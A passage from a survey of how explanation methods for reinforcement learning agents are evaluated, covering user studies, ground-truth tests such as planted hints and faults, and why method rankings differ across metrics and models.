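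Septon and colleagues suspect that reward bars suited their question too well. A chart of expected reward by source comes close to showing people which source the agent prefers. They also think the driving task allowed too few different behaviours for the choice of clips to matter. A further complication is that the groups with reward bars saw still images, while the others saw videos.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested whether watching clips of an agent helps people predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The agent could reach its goal from one room of a four-room grid but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten clips, then saw the agent start in the room where it usually failed and picked its real behaviour from three options.

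People who saw random clips were right 4% of the time, and people who saw "critical" clips, in which the agent was most certain of its action, were right 14.6% of the time. People who saw "counterfactual" clips, in which a separate policy first moved the agent to varied parts of the grid, did best, at 36.4%. But guessing would give 33.3%, and each group had only ten people.

So the winning clips barely helped, and the random and critical clips misled people, probably because they never showed the agent in the room used for the test. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Other participants, who predicted only whether the agent would succeed, scored between 63% and 69% depending on the type of clip, and the differences were not significant.

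### Two explanations together

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, introduced COViz, which shows two versions of the next few seconds of driving. In one, the car takes the agent's chosen action, and in the other it starts with the second-best action. COViz can select the states where this difference matters most by comparing the state-values at the end of the two versions:

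I(s) = |V(s_chosen) − V(s_alternative)|

They used this instead of the gap between Q-values because a car can often undo one unusual action immediately. The two versions then look almost identical, even if the Q-values at the start were far apart.

The team tested COViz, reward bars and a combination of the two. In the first study, 115 people each saw either one type of explanation or only clips of the agent. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types. Participants again had to say which of two rewards the agent prioritized. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

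| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 0.31 | not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination scored higher than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001). Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised its score, but it scored almost the same in the first study, which did not have this problem.

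Combining explanations doesn't always help. In Septon and colleagues' study, adding HIGHLIGHTS to reward bars brought no significant overall benefit. In Anderson and colleagues' study, having both saliency maps and reward bars sometimes made people's predictions worse. COViz and reward bars may combine well because COViz shows what would happen and reward bars show why the agent prefers it.

### Which results repeated

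Nobody has repeated Towers and colleagues' comparison of their four methods, but a few pairs of methods from the other studies have been compared more than once.

| Pair | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS and randomly chosen states | Pac-Man, picking objects (Huber, Weitz and colleagues) | HIGHLIGHTS better, p = 0.008 |
| | Pac-Man, choosing an agent (Huber, Weitz and colleagues) | HIGHLIGHTS better, p = 0.014 |
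| | Pac-Man, comparing rewards (Septon and colleagues) | HIGHLIGHTS better, p = 0.002 |
| | Driving, comparing rewards (Septon and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS | Driving (Septon and colleagues) | Reward bars better, p = 0.017 |
| | Pac-Man (Septon and colleagues) | Reward bars better, p < 0.001 |
| COViz and reward bars | Driving, first study (Amitai and colleagues) | No significant difference, p = 0.22 |
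| | Driving, second study (Amitai and colleagues) | No significant difference, p = 0.064 |
| Counterfactual and critical clips | Grid, recognizing behaviour (Frost and colleagues) | Counterfactual better, p < 0.05 |
| | Grid, predicting success (Frost and colleagues) | No significant difference |

HIGHLIGHTS is the most informative case, because its advantage over random states held for new participants, new agents and a new question in Pac-Man, but not when the task changed to driving. Neither comparison of COViz with reward bars established a difference, but with about 30 people per group, this doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Reward bars scored slightly higher both times.

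These repetitions aren't independent, because Frost and colleagues ran both tests in their paper and Ofra Amir co-wrote the other three papers in the table.

Separate teams agree to some extent on the simpler question of whether an explanation is better than none. Reward bars helped in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game and in both of Septon and colleagues' tasks. Saliency maps had a weak effect on descriptions of the agent's strategy in Anderson and colleagues' study (p = 0.086) and, when added to HIGHLIGHTS clips, in Huber, Weitz and colleagues' study (p = 0.088). Neither result is significant at the usual 5% level, but both effects are in the same direction.

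### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Of the 49 people in Amitai and colleagues' second study, 28 ranked COViz first among the explanations, although it led to the fewest correct answers. The combination led to the most correct answers, but 26 people ranked it last. One participant called it "too confusing". In the first study, people who saw only clips had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest accuracy, but the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

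Ratings aren't always this misleading. For the task of analysing each agent, participants in Huber, Weitz and colleagues' study were significantly more satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones, and they also scored higher with them. Participants in Towers and colleagues' study rated the most accurate method highest, though their ratings misordered the others.

A more practical danger is that an engineer will be confident in a wrong answer about an agent's goal. With the next-action text, Towers and colleagues' participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, and about 28% of those were correct. With SARFA, they were confident in 188, and about 24% of those were correct. Both rates are close to what guessing would produce.

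With the video, however, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident, excluding five answers marked "very unconfident". The video led to more correct answers and also gave people a better sense of when to trust themselves. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should collect ratings alongside objective scores because a strong false belief about an agent can be worse than no explanation.

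Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings cannot establish whether an explanation works. Their comparison of the four methods supports this. But their finding that individual users' ratings barely correlate with accuracy is harder to interpret, because each person answered only four questions per method. A person who can identify the goal half the time would get at most one question right in 31% of such tests, and this much noise would hide a moderate correlation.

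They acknowledge the problem and say they would consider asking five or six questions per method in a new study, or testing three methods with ten to twelve questions each. They would also improve the instructions, which confused several participants, and add attention checks throughout the survey. They note that their agents sometimes made poor moves, which makes a goal harder to recognize however good the explanation is. They trained only one agent for each goal, so stronger agents might have produced a different ranking of the methods.

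## Tests against a known answer

Towers and colleagues knew each agent's goal because they had chosen its rewards, but they didn't know why it made any particular move. Most of the comparisons so far have the same limitation. When two metrics rank the methods differently, nobody can check which ranking is right without knowing the correct explanation. Five teams have tried to get closer to knowing that explanation. The table orders their tests by how much the researchers know, from least to most.

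| Test | What the researchers know | Methods tested so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marked chess pieces | Which pieces experts consider important | Three scoring formulas and a version of LIME |
| Altered games | What changed in the game | Three kinds of saliency map |
| Planted hint | One thing the agent had good reason to use | Noise Sensitivity |
| Planted fault | What is wrong with the agent | None yet |
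| Fully known console | Every byte of the machine that runs the game | None yet |

So far, the tests with the most knowledge behind them have compared the fewest methods.

### Chess pieces that experts marked

Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that matter for each move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it.

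The team compared SARFA's formula with Noise Sensitivity's and with the fall in the chosen move's Q-value, which Occlusion Sensitivity also uses. For all three, the team removed one piece at a time, so only the formula differed. In most of the Atari comparisons, the methods also altered the screen in different ways.

The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen important piece gets a higher saliency score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Random saliency scores would give 0.5 and perfect ones 1. SARFA reached 0.92 and beat both other formulas. Removing a random unimportant piece from each puzzle left its score at 0.92.

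This result measures agreement with human experts, who marked what makes the move good rather than how Stockfish, the chess program under study, found it. Stockfish searches through many possible continuations and may prefer a move because of a defence that no human considered. A method that faithfully showed this reason would score lower. But what makes a move good for a person and why a program chooses it are probably closer in chess than in most games. If a move works only because a knight protects a bishop, removing the knight ruins the move for both.

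The test suits methods that can treat a piece as a unit. It excludes gradient-based methods because Stockfish is not differentiable. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces also can't reveal the importance of an empty square, such as one on an open line for a rook. The thesis *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapted LIME to move pieces as well as remove them. On 102 puzzles, the adapted method performed about as well as the existing ones.

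Puri and colleagues also gave 15 puzzles to 40 weaker players, rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with one of the three maps or no map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Noise Sensitivity's formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Fall in the move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

If each condition received a quarter of the 600 answers, SARFA's lead over no map is nearly three standard errors. The order of the other conditions is less certain because the paper's text describes the Q-value maps as marginally better than no map, but its table shows that people solved fewer than half as many puzzles with them as with no map. SARFA's win shows that its maps are good hints for solving puzzles, but a map could be a good hint by marking the pieces in the solution, whether or not the program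 relied on those pieces.

### Claims tested in altered games

People usually look at a saliency map to draw a conclusion about the agent. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined whether such conclusions are justified. In a set of 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence, and extracted 46 claims about agents' behaviour. All 46 equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also explained the behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

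In one of those three cases, researchers suspected from the maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its route. They placed an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent didn't collect it. Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the other claims and tested none of them further. Some claims would be hard to test, such as one that a Seaquest agent shoots a diver because it has "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy.

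Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should specify which object is salient, what this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. The experimenter then changes the game and checks whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as predicted. They did this with ToyBox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every brick or enemy. Unlike blurring or blacking out pixels, changing the game itself produces a normal-looking screen.

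They trained one agent for Breakout and one for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and tested three kinds of map:

- **Jacobian maps** use the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel.
- **Perturbation maps** come from Noise Sensitivity.
- **Object maps** cover a whole object with the background colour and measure the change in output.

In Amidar, the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player, which could mean that the agent uses the score to guide its route. The team altered the displayed score in four ways, without changing anything else in the game, and recorded the agent's reward and the score display's brightness on the maps over 1,000 time steps. The table shows how strongly changes in reward and brightness were correlated.

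| Displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every few steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Set to a random number every few steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The alterations harmed the agent to different degrees, usually by leading to an early death, but the brightness of the score display followed almost the same course each time. The correlations are weak for all three kinds of map. (The text reports only one of the object-map correlations as significant, but the table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.) Even these may be partly artificial. After a death, the team set the saliency to zero and froze the reward, so deaths alone could make the two change together.

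The maps correctly marked the score as important, since altering it did harm the agent, but they didn't show how the agent used the score or which alterations would do the most damage. In the Atari benchmark, SARFA's maps left out the score display in Pac-Man, which counted in its favour. This result makes that omission less clearly a strength, because an agent may have learned to rely on the score.

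The Breakout experiment tested the popular claim that agents aim the ball at tunnels through the brick wall. When the team moved the tunnel sideways, its brightness on the map changed with its position. This counts against the general claim, but the map may still have been faithful, because the agent may have learned to use a tunnel in only one place.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest ideas to test by experiment but can't explain behaviour by themselves. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) gives similar evidence from robot arms. Two agents each lost more than 70% of their performance when an extra object appeared in view. One agent's map showed strong saliency on the object, while the other's showed very little.

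Researchers could use altered games to compare any methods that lead to claims about objects in a game, including gradient-based ones. A method would do better if people's conclusions from it held up more often in the altered games. Nobody has yet run this comparison, and its result would depend partly on who wrote the claims. Atrey and colleagues wrote theirs after watching several episodes, and another team might have drawn more cautious conclusions from the same saliency maps.

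### A planted hint

Researchers can also give an agent a cue to rely on and check whether the explanation finds it. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games. The pixels encoded an expert agent's most probable action. New agents learned to predict the expert's action, which they could do by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents learned from screens with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game.

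Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents played at least as well as the human baselines. The team couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play. Noise Sensitivity's maps clearly differed between the two kinds in all three games, and highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that could use them.

Non-experts could also see the difference. The team showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who correctly chose the control agent rose from 11 to 18, and the number who chose the hint-reader fell from 15 to 8. Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the same videos again.

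Greydanus and colleagues tested only their own method this way, and they judged the maps by eye. But the test could be applied to any method that produces a saliency map, and a simple score would be the share of saliency that falls on the hint pixels. Control agents would be a useful check, since a method that also highlights the hint for them may just be reacting to bright pixels.

The right answer is only partly known even here. In some frames, the hint-reading agents' maps also highlighted the ball, and the experiment can't show whether this was a mistake. Scrambling the hint during play and measuring how much worse each agent plays would show how much it depends on the hint. The hint is also easy to find because it sits apart from the rest of the game. Several methods might find it equally well and still disagree about the ghosts and pellets in Pac-Man. Success on this test would therefore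 show that a method can expose a crude shortcut, which is useful when checking an agent before release, but not that it ranks ordinary objects correctly.

### A planted fault

The repair test that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026 is called EvalXRL. Each trial has four steps:

1. The researchers plant a fault by editing the training code or the environment.
2. A coding model receives the faulty agent, the source code and one explanation method, packaged with papers, instructions and tools.
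3. The model runs the method as often as its budget allows, changes the code or retrains the agent, and submits a repair.
4. A separate copy of the environment, which the model can't alter, measures how well the repaired agent performs.

The repair score compares the performance P of the repaired, faulty and fault-free agents:

score = (P_repaired − P_faulty) / (P_fault-free − P_faulty)

The score is limited to the range 0 to 1. If the fault-free agent earns 10 points, the faulty one 2 and the repaired one 8, the repair recovers 6 of the 8 lost points, so the score is 0.75.

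A capable coding model might repair the agent without any explanation, so the benchmark includes a no-method baseline. If the model reaches 6 points unaided, the baseline is 4/8 = 0.5 and the explanation method gets credit only for the remaining 0.25. In a second control, Rachum and colleagues tell the model in plain words what the fault is. They expect this model to score below 1 sometimes, because a known fault isn't always easy to fix. They don't treat its score as a strict upper limit, since an explanation might point to the repair more directly than a description of the fault.

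One of the planned faults lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, which makes the agent undervalue distant rewards. At the fork in the path, the treasure would then be worth only 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9 points, so the agent would take the coin. A saliency map that highlighted the coin would be accurate but wouldn't reveal that the lower discount factor caused the choice.

The coding model might also notice the 0.3 in the source code. If it can repair the agent without help, no method can improve on the baseline for that fault. Other planned faults involve no mistake in the code. For example, an agent that learned to cool a data centre in summer has to cool it in winter.

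Rachum and colleagues also predict that at least one explanation method will lead to worse repairs than using no method, because it will draw attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. To detect this, they will use a version of the score that can fall below 0.

EvalXRL could compare more kinds of explanation than any of the other tests here. The planned methods include attributions, reward bars, decision trees, programs, HIGHLIGHTS clips and written explanations of actions. The team intends to start with three or four of these and run at least six repairs for each combination of method and fault.

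A win would show that a method, as packaged, helps a coding model fix this set of faults. Better instructions could raise the score without any change to the method, so Rachum and colleagues plan to publish the packages and invite the methods' inventors to submit their own. The model may also recognize textbook faults from its training data. Language models read text differently from how people read pictures, so the ranking may not hold for human engineers. The team suggests checking this with about 12 people and regards the benchmark as a filter until then.

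EvalXRL had no published pilot results by early December 2026. The earlier work it cites suggests two different outcomes. In 2021, Olson and colleagues hid the ship's position from a Space Invaders agent, and their explanations raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. But in ALMANACS, a benchmark in which a language model uses explanations to predict another model's behaviour, no explanation method led to better predictions than giving no explanation. If EvalXRL gives a similar result, it will not produce a meaningful ranking.

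### A console with no hidden parts

Planting a fault gives researchers one known fact about an agent whose network they otherwise don't understand. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, instead built a complex system that they understand completely, a software copy of the Atari 2600 console, whose games appear in many of these comparisons. In test runs of 64 games, every byte of memory and every pixel matched the emulator that DeepMind released with its deep Q-network.

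The idea follows an experiment from neuroscience. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard methods for studying brains to a simulation of the type of microprocessor on which the Atari's processor is based. The methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip was organized. Because the chip's design was known, the methods were clearly at fault.

Modern gradient-based methods couldn't have taken part in that experiment, because a computer works in discrete steps. A tiny change to a joystick signal either does nothing or flips a bit, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues solve this by calculating each value as

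value = soft + stop(hard − soft)

where "hard" is the exact result and "soft" is a smooth approximation. The instruction "stop" makes the gradient calculation treat the bracket as a constant. The two soft terms cancel, so the console always computes the exact result, but the gradient comes from the smooth version.

They demonstrated the console with Space Invaders by asking which pixels depend on pushing the joystick right. The correct answer is the player's cannon. An ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, which would mean the joystick has no effect on the screen. It was zero because the game stores the cannon's position as a whole number. After they smoothed that one step, all the gradient fell on the cannon. The reverse calculation, from the cannon's movement back to the joystick, gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down.

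The ordinary gradient's failure is the more informative result because it shows that testing on the console can reveal a wrong explanation. The smoothed version's success is less surprising, since Maier and colleagues knew which step blocked the gradient and smoothed that step themselves.

Researchers could use the console to compare most attribution methods, including those that use gradients and those that alter the input. The inputs could be the joystick, the memory or the bytes of the game's program. If a method did best, that would show it finds real causes in a complicated machine, but it might not do best on a neural network. For instance, the ordinary gradient failed because a position was a whole number, and the networks in these studies have smoother internal calculations.

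A larger limitation is that knowing how the console works doesn't explain how an agent playing on it makes decisions. If a deep Q-network played Space Invaders on this console, researchers could trace exactly how its decision to move right changed the screen, but they still wouldn't know why it chose to move right. Maier and colleagues say they neither rank attribution methods nor study a trained agent, and they leave both for later work. The console might help with agents indirectly, because researchers could use it to make precise changes to the memory of 64 original games and run tests like those of Atrey and colleagues on all of them.

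Knowing a system completely doesn't always determine a single correct attribution. In the example with one key and three chests, the formula for the agent's value is fully known, but integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion sensitivity each assign the credit differently. Researchers can use a known system to check whether a method credited an input that had no influence or missed one that did. But when two inputs work together, researchers have to decide how an explanation should divide the credit before they can say which method is right.

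## Why the rankings change

The ranking of explanation methods can change from one evaluation to the next for five reasons. The methods and metrics may measure different quantities, a metric may resemble one of the methods, altered inputs may be unlike the network's training data, the trained models may differ, and the gaps between methods may be smaller than the noise.

Comparisons on agents usually change several factors at once, as *XRL-Bench* did with its basketball game. Image classifiers are easier to test, and researchers have varied one factor at a time on them, so much of the evidence below comes from classifiers. Because classifiers have no delayed rewards or state-values, this evidence shows what can happen with agents but not how often.

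### Metrics that measure different things

Attribution methods often disagree about a single prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman's rho below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that 84% of practitioners in the same study had encountered conflicting explanations.

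Two metrics can rank the same explanation methods differently when they depend on different parts of the explanation. Suppose an agent's output is a sum to which the ball contributes 6, the paddle 3, the bricks 1 and the wall 0. One method ranks the objects, from most to least important, as ball, wall, bricks, paddle. A second method ranks them as paddle, ball, bricks, wall. If a metric removes the top-ranked object, the output falls by 6 for the first method and 3 for the second, so the first method scores better. If a metric instead removes the bottom-ranked object, which should not change the output, the output falls by 3 for the first method and 0 for the second, so the second method scores better.

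In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) sorted 13 metrics for image classifiers by which pixels they depend on. Six depend on the most important pixels, three on the least important and four on the whole attribution map. Across eight datasets, the metrics seemed to measure different underlying properties, as Tomsett and colleagues had found with fewer metrics and one classifier.

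Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, isolated the effect of removal order. They ranked eight attribution methods on each of nine combinations of dataset and classifier, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. None of the nine pairs of rankings had a rank correlation (rho) above 0.8, the study's threshold for strong agreement.

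Some metrics measure the data more than the model. ROAR removes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. Gevaert and colleagues exclude it from their benchmark because the new network can learn to use other pixels. This problem also matters for agents. Most of the features of Engelhardt and colleagues' Hopper robot were essential to the trained agent but not to agents trained without them.

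The ranking of readable copies of a policy also depends on whether they are judged by how often they match the agent's choices or by how much reward they earn. On Lunar Lander, *ReShap* copied a deep Q-network agent as a decision tree and as a logistic regression. The tree chose the agent's action in 78.0% of states and the regression in 73.0%, but the tree earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward, while the regression earned 198.4%.

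*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest test of how far metrics disagree. It covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, in 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and classifier. The metrics fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness to small changes, and complexity. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics in a group gave it ranks that were closer together than random ranks.

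For KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For Occlusion Sensitivity, DeepLIFT and two other methods, they agreed in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or the classifier. A single metric is therefore a fair guide to only some methods, and a reader can't tell which ones from one score.

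### Metrics that resemble a method

A method has an advantage when it alters the input in nearly the same way as the metric does. The clearest evidence from agents comes from the Atari benchmark, where changing only the colour of the patches moved Occlusion Sensitivity from sixth place to first.

LATEC shows that a metric can also favour a style of map. Its three complexity metrics reward maps that concentrate on a few pixels, and they treat each pixel separately, so a compact patch over one object counts as more complex than a few scattered dots. On images, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranked first on all three metrics. This method passes the output back through the network layer by layer and tends to mark very few pixels. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth patches, had an average rank of 12 out of 17.

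Klein and colleagues think this ranking is backwards, because Grad-CAM's maps look more localized and less noisy. The complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but they share a limitation. Agreement among metrics is weak evidence that a ranking is right if the metrics work in the same way.

### Inputs the network has never seen

In a deletion test, masking pixels can produce an image that looks unfamiliar to the network, which may then react to the damage as well as to the missing information. This can change how explanation methods rank because their maps have different shapes. If one method's top pixels form a solid block and another's are scattered, removing the same number of pixels leaves two very different images. To limit the effect, Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels.

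Unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to be the whole reason the rankings disagree. If they were the main cause, a more natural fill should make the rankings more similar. Duan and colleagues tried a fill called ROAD, which replaces each removed pixel with a noisy estimate based on its neighbours. They applied it to two classifiers trained on different datasets and removed pixels in both orders, which gave four rankings. No two had a rho above 0.8. However, four rankings are few, and the filled images are still not natural.

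Agents pose an extra difficulty when a metric reruns the episode, because one artificial screen can prompt an odd action that leads to many real states the agent never visited in training. Changing the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues did, keeps the screens looking normal, but the agent can still reach unfamiliar situations.

### How much depends on the model

Two networks can solve the same task by relying on different information, and a method may describe one of them better than the other. Duan and colleagues compared three classifiers on three datasets. When only the classifier changed, rho exceeded 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons, both between the same two networks on photographs of food. When only the dataset changed, it did so in 5 of 18. (A new dataset also means a newly trained network, so the second figure isn't a pure effect of the task.)

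Klein and colleagues report almost the opposite in LATEC, where rankings usually carried over between datasets and classifiers as long as the type of input stayed the same. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Duan and colleagues set a high threshold, since a rho of 0.75 among eight methods would already arise by chance less than one time in 20. Klein and colleagues average the size of each method's shift in rank across whole groups of metrics, which smooths out swaps on any one metric.

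LATEC also found exceptions. The ranks of LRP, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM's relatives changed a good deal between types of network, and the type of input mattered even more. On faithfulness, LIME had an average rank of 14.7 out of 17 for images but 5.2 out of 14 for point clouds (three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points). However, LIME used only ten altered copies of each input, far fewer than the patches or points it had to score, so both ranks are for a very rough version of the method.

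### A ranking of models is not a ranking of methods

Elangovan and Ting studied how model and method interact by training three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first with most of each network frozen and then with more of its layers free to change. They measured how much the areas highlighted by a saliency map overlapped between the two phases, with 1 meaning the areas were identical. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly in both phases, so that corrected mistakes could not explain changes in the maps.

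| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last under both methods and the rank correlation (rho) is 0.5, so this is not the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe. Their main conclusion, that nobody should call a network's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them, still holds.

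The same six numbers can also be used to compare the stability of the two methods. LayerCAM scores higher on all three networks, but its lead shrinks from as much as 0.134 to 0.009 on DenseNet201, where the methods are practically tied. Model and method therefore interact. The interaction changes the ranking of the networks in this paper, but not the ranking of the methods. If LayerCAM's average lead had been smaller, the same interaction could have reversed it.

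A stable map isn't necessarily a faithful one either, since it may have missed a real change in the network.

### What changes from agent to agent

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* provides the best evidence that agents differ in what they rely on. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four Atari games, 160 in all, using the same network design up to the final layer. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, learn a policy directly, while DQN and QR-DQN estimate future rewards. The researchers then added up the saliency on each object.

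In Breakout, the DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the others played about as well as before. The difference in the saliency maps therefore reflected a real difference between the agents. In all four games, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar saliency than agents trained with different ones.

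DQN and QR-DQN store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. The size of this store, rather than the algorithm itself, may be the cause. Larger stores raised the share of saliency on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller stores performed better with recoloured bricks.

The study didn't rank saliency methods, but its results hint at how a ranking could depend on the agent. The researchers repeated the Breakout analysis with three other methods, and all three also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more importance than the other methods did, although recolouring showed that these agents hardly needed the bricks' original colour. In a test based on recolouring, SmoothGrad would probably score worse than the other methods on A2C and PPO, but the test might not separate the methods on DQN and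 QR-DQN.

*ReShap* found smaller differences on Lunar Lander, where vertical speed was the most influential feature by SHAP score for all three agents. Altitude ranked second for DQN and PPO, while horizontal position ranked second for A2C. On the paper's two Atari games, the A2C agents always took the same action, so there was no variation in their choices for attribution methods to explain.

The Lunar Lander results also include a ranking that changes from one agent to another, even though the task and metric stay the same. The table shows the share of each agent's reward that its copies earned.

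| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The tree wins for A2C and loses for the other two. This suggests that the ranking depends on the algorithm, but another training run of the same algorithm might also have changed the order. The percentages also exaggerate differences for weak agents, because they are relative to a small reward.

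Evidence is mixed on whether rankings change with training time. Duan and colleagues found that the ranking of eight methods hardly changed between epochs 50 and 200 of one classifier's training. But in the StateMask paper's Connect 4 results, EDGE ranked last of three methods on a half-trained agent and first on the fully trained one. What an agent relies on can change a great deal early in training. The Breakout agents' saliency shifted from the bricks and score to the ball and paddle before their play noticeably improved.

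An agent also changes its own test data as it learns, because a better agent reaches states that a worse one never reaches. A classifier, by contrast, can be tested on the same photographs at epoch 50 and epoch 200. The attention study kept the test data constant for agents by using a fixed set of 50 inputs throughout.

### Gaps smaller than the noise

A small difference in score can move a method a full place in a ranking. If the true gap between two methods equals the standard error of the measured gap, a single study would put them in the wrong order 16% of the time, and two independent studies would order them differently 27% of the time. Seven methods spaced this way form six neighbouring pairs, so one or two pairs would typically swap between the studies even if the task, model and metric were the same.

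Noise of this size explains swaps between methods ranked next to each other, but not a reversal of the whole ranking, such as the one caused by changing the fill on Pac-Man.

Noise in the rankings comes from both the choice of states and the training run. Testing 10,000 states instead of 1,000 reduces the noise from the choice of states, but not the noise from training, because the same algorithm produces a different network each time. Most comparisons of attribution methods on agents used one agent per task, so their standard errors don't show how well the result would hold for another agent trained the same way.

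### Why no explanation fits everywhere

Some disagreement would remain even with perfect measurements. Elangovan and Ting cite a "no free lunch" theorem by Han and colleagues (2022), which rests on three assumptions. The first is that an explanation is a simple formula g, such as a weighted sum of the features, that approximates the network's output f near one input. The second is that no formula of the allowed kind matches the network everywhere. The third is that a tester may check the explanation on any inputs, including ones far from the original input.

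Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any allowed formula can achieve:

d = min_g max_x |f(x) − g(x)|

By the second assumption, d is greater than 0, so every formula, however accurate near the input it explains, has an error of at least d on some other input. A tester who includes that input will find the explanation wrong.

For the agent with keys and chests, the value is the number of chests it can open, which is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. Suppose it can hold up to four keys and find up to four chests. The explanation "the value equals the number of keys" is exactly right with one key and three chests, and whenever keys don't outnumber chests. With four keys and no chests, it predicts 4, but the true value is 0.

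No other weighted sum avoids the problem. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the predictions for (0 keys, 0 chests) and (4, 4) have the same total as those for (4, 0) and (0, 4). The true values add up to 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The four errors must make up this difference of 4, so at least one must be 1 or more.

The theorem rules out a method that ranks first for every possible set of altered inputs, but it doesn't make all methods equally good. Once the tester fixes the set, some formula fits those inputs best, and a method that finds it deserves to rank first. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so the input that exposes the error may never occur in play. It doesn't apply to explanations that don't approximate the network's output, such as a video of the agent.

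Sarpong and Commey are more optimistic. In their view, asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. They trace many disagreements to choices that authors leave unstated, including what a feature's absence means and which baseline is used. They give authors a checklist for reporting these choices.

Some disagreement disappears when the choices match, as with KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values. One version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the distance from the baseline shrinks. In ReLU networks without bias terms, one version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. If two such methods rank far apart in a benchmark, the difference must come from their settings or approximations.

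Two methods can disagree even when they explain the same output from the same baseline. In the game with one key and three chests, integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently. Two sets of Shapley values can also differ if they fill in hidden features differently, as with the car that follows road signs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of filling them in agree only when the features are independent. Features in a game seldom are. For example, a good player's paddle follows the ball.

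Matching is even harder between types of agent. DQN and PPO agents output different quantities, so a researcher explaining the output of both has to choose something they share, such as which action each agent picks.

### What a pooled ranking hides

A common response to conflicting rankings is to combine them. Duan and colleagues propose a score called Meta-Rank, which treats each combination of dataset, model and metric as one test case. For methods p and q, let P be the share of test cases in which p ranks above q. Then

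L(p, q) = log(P / (1 − P))

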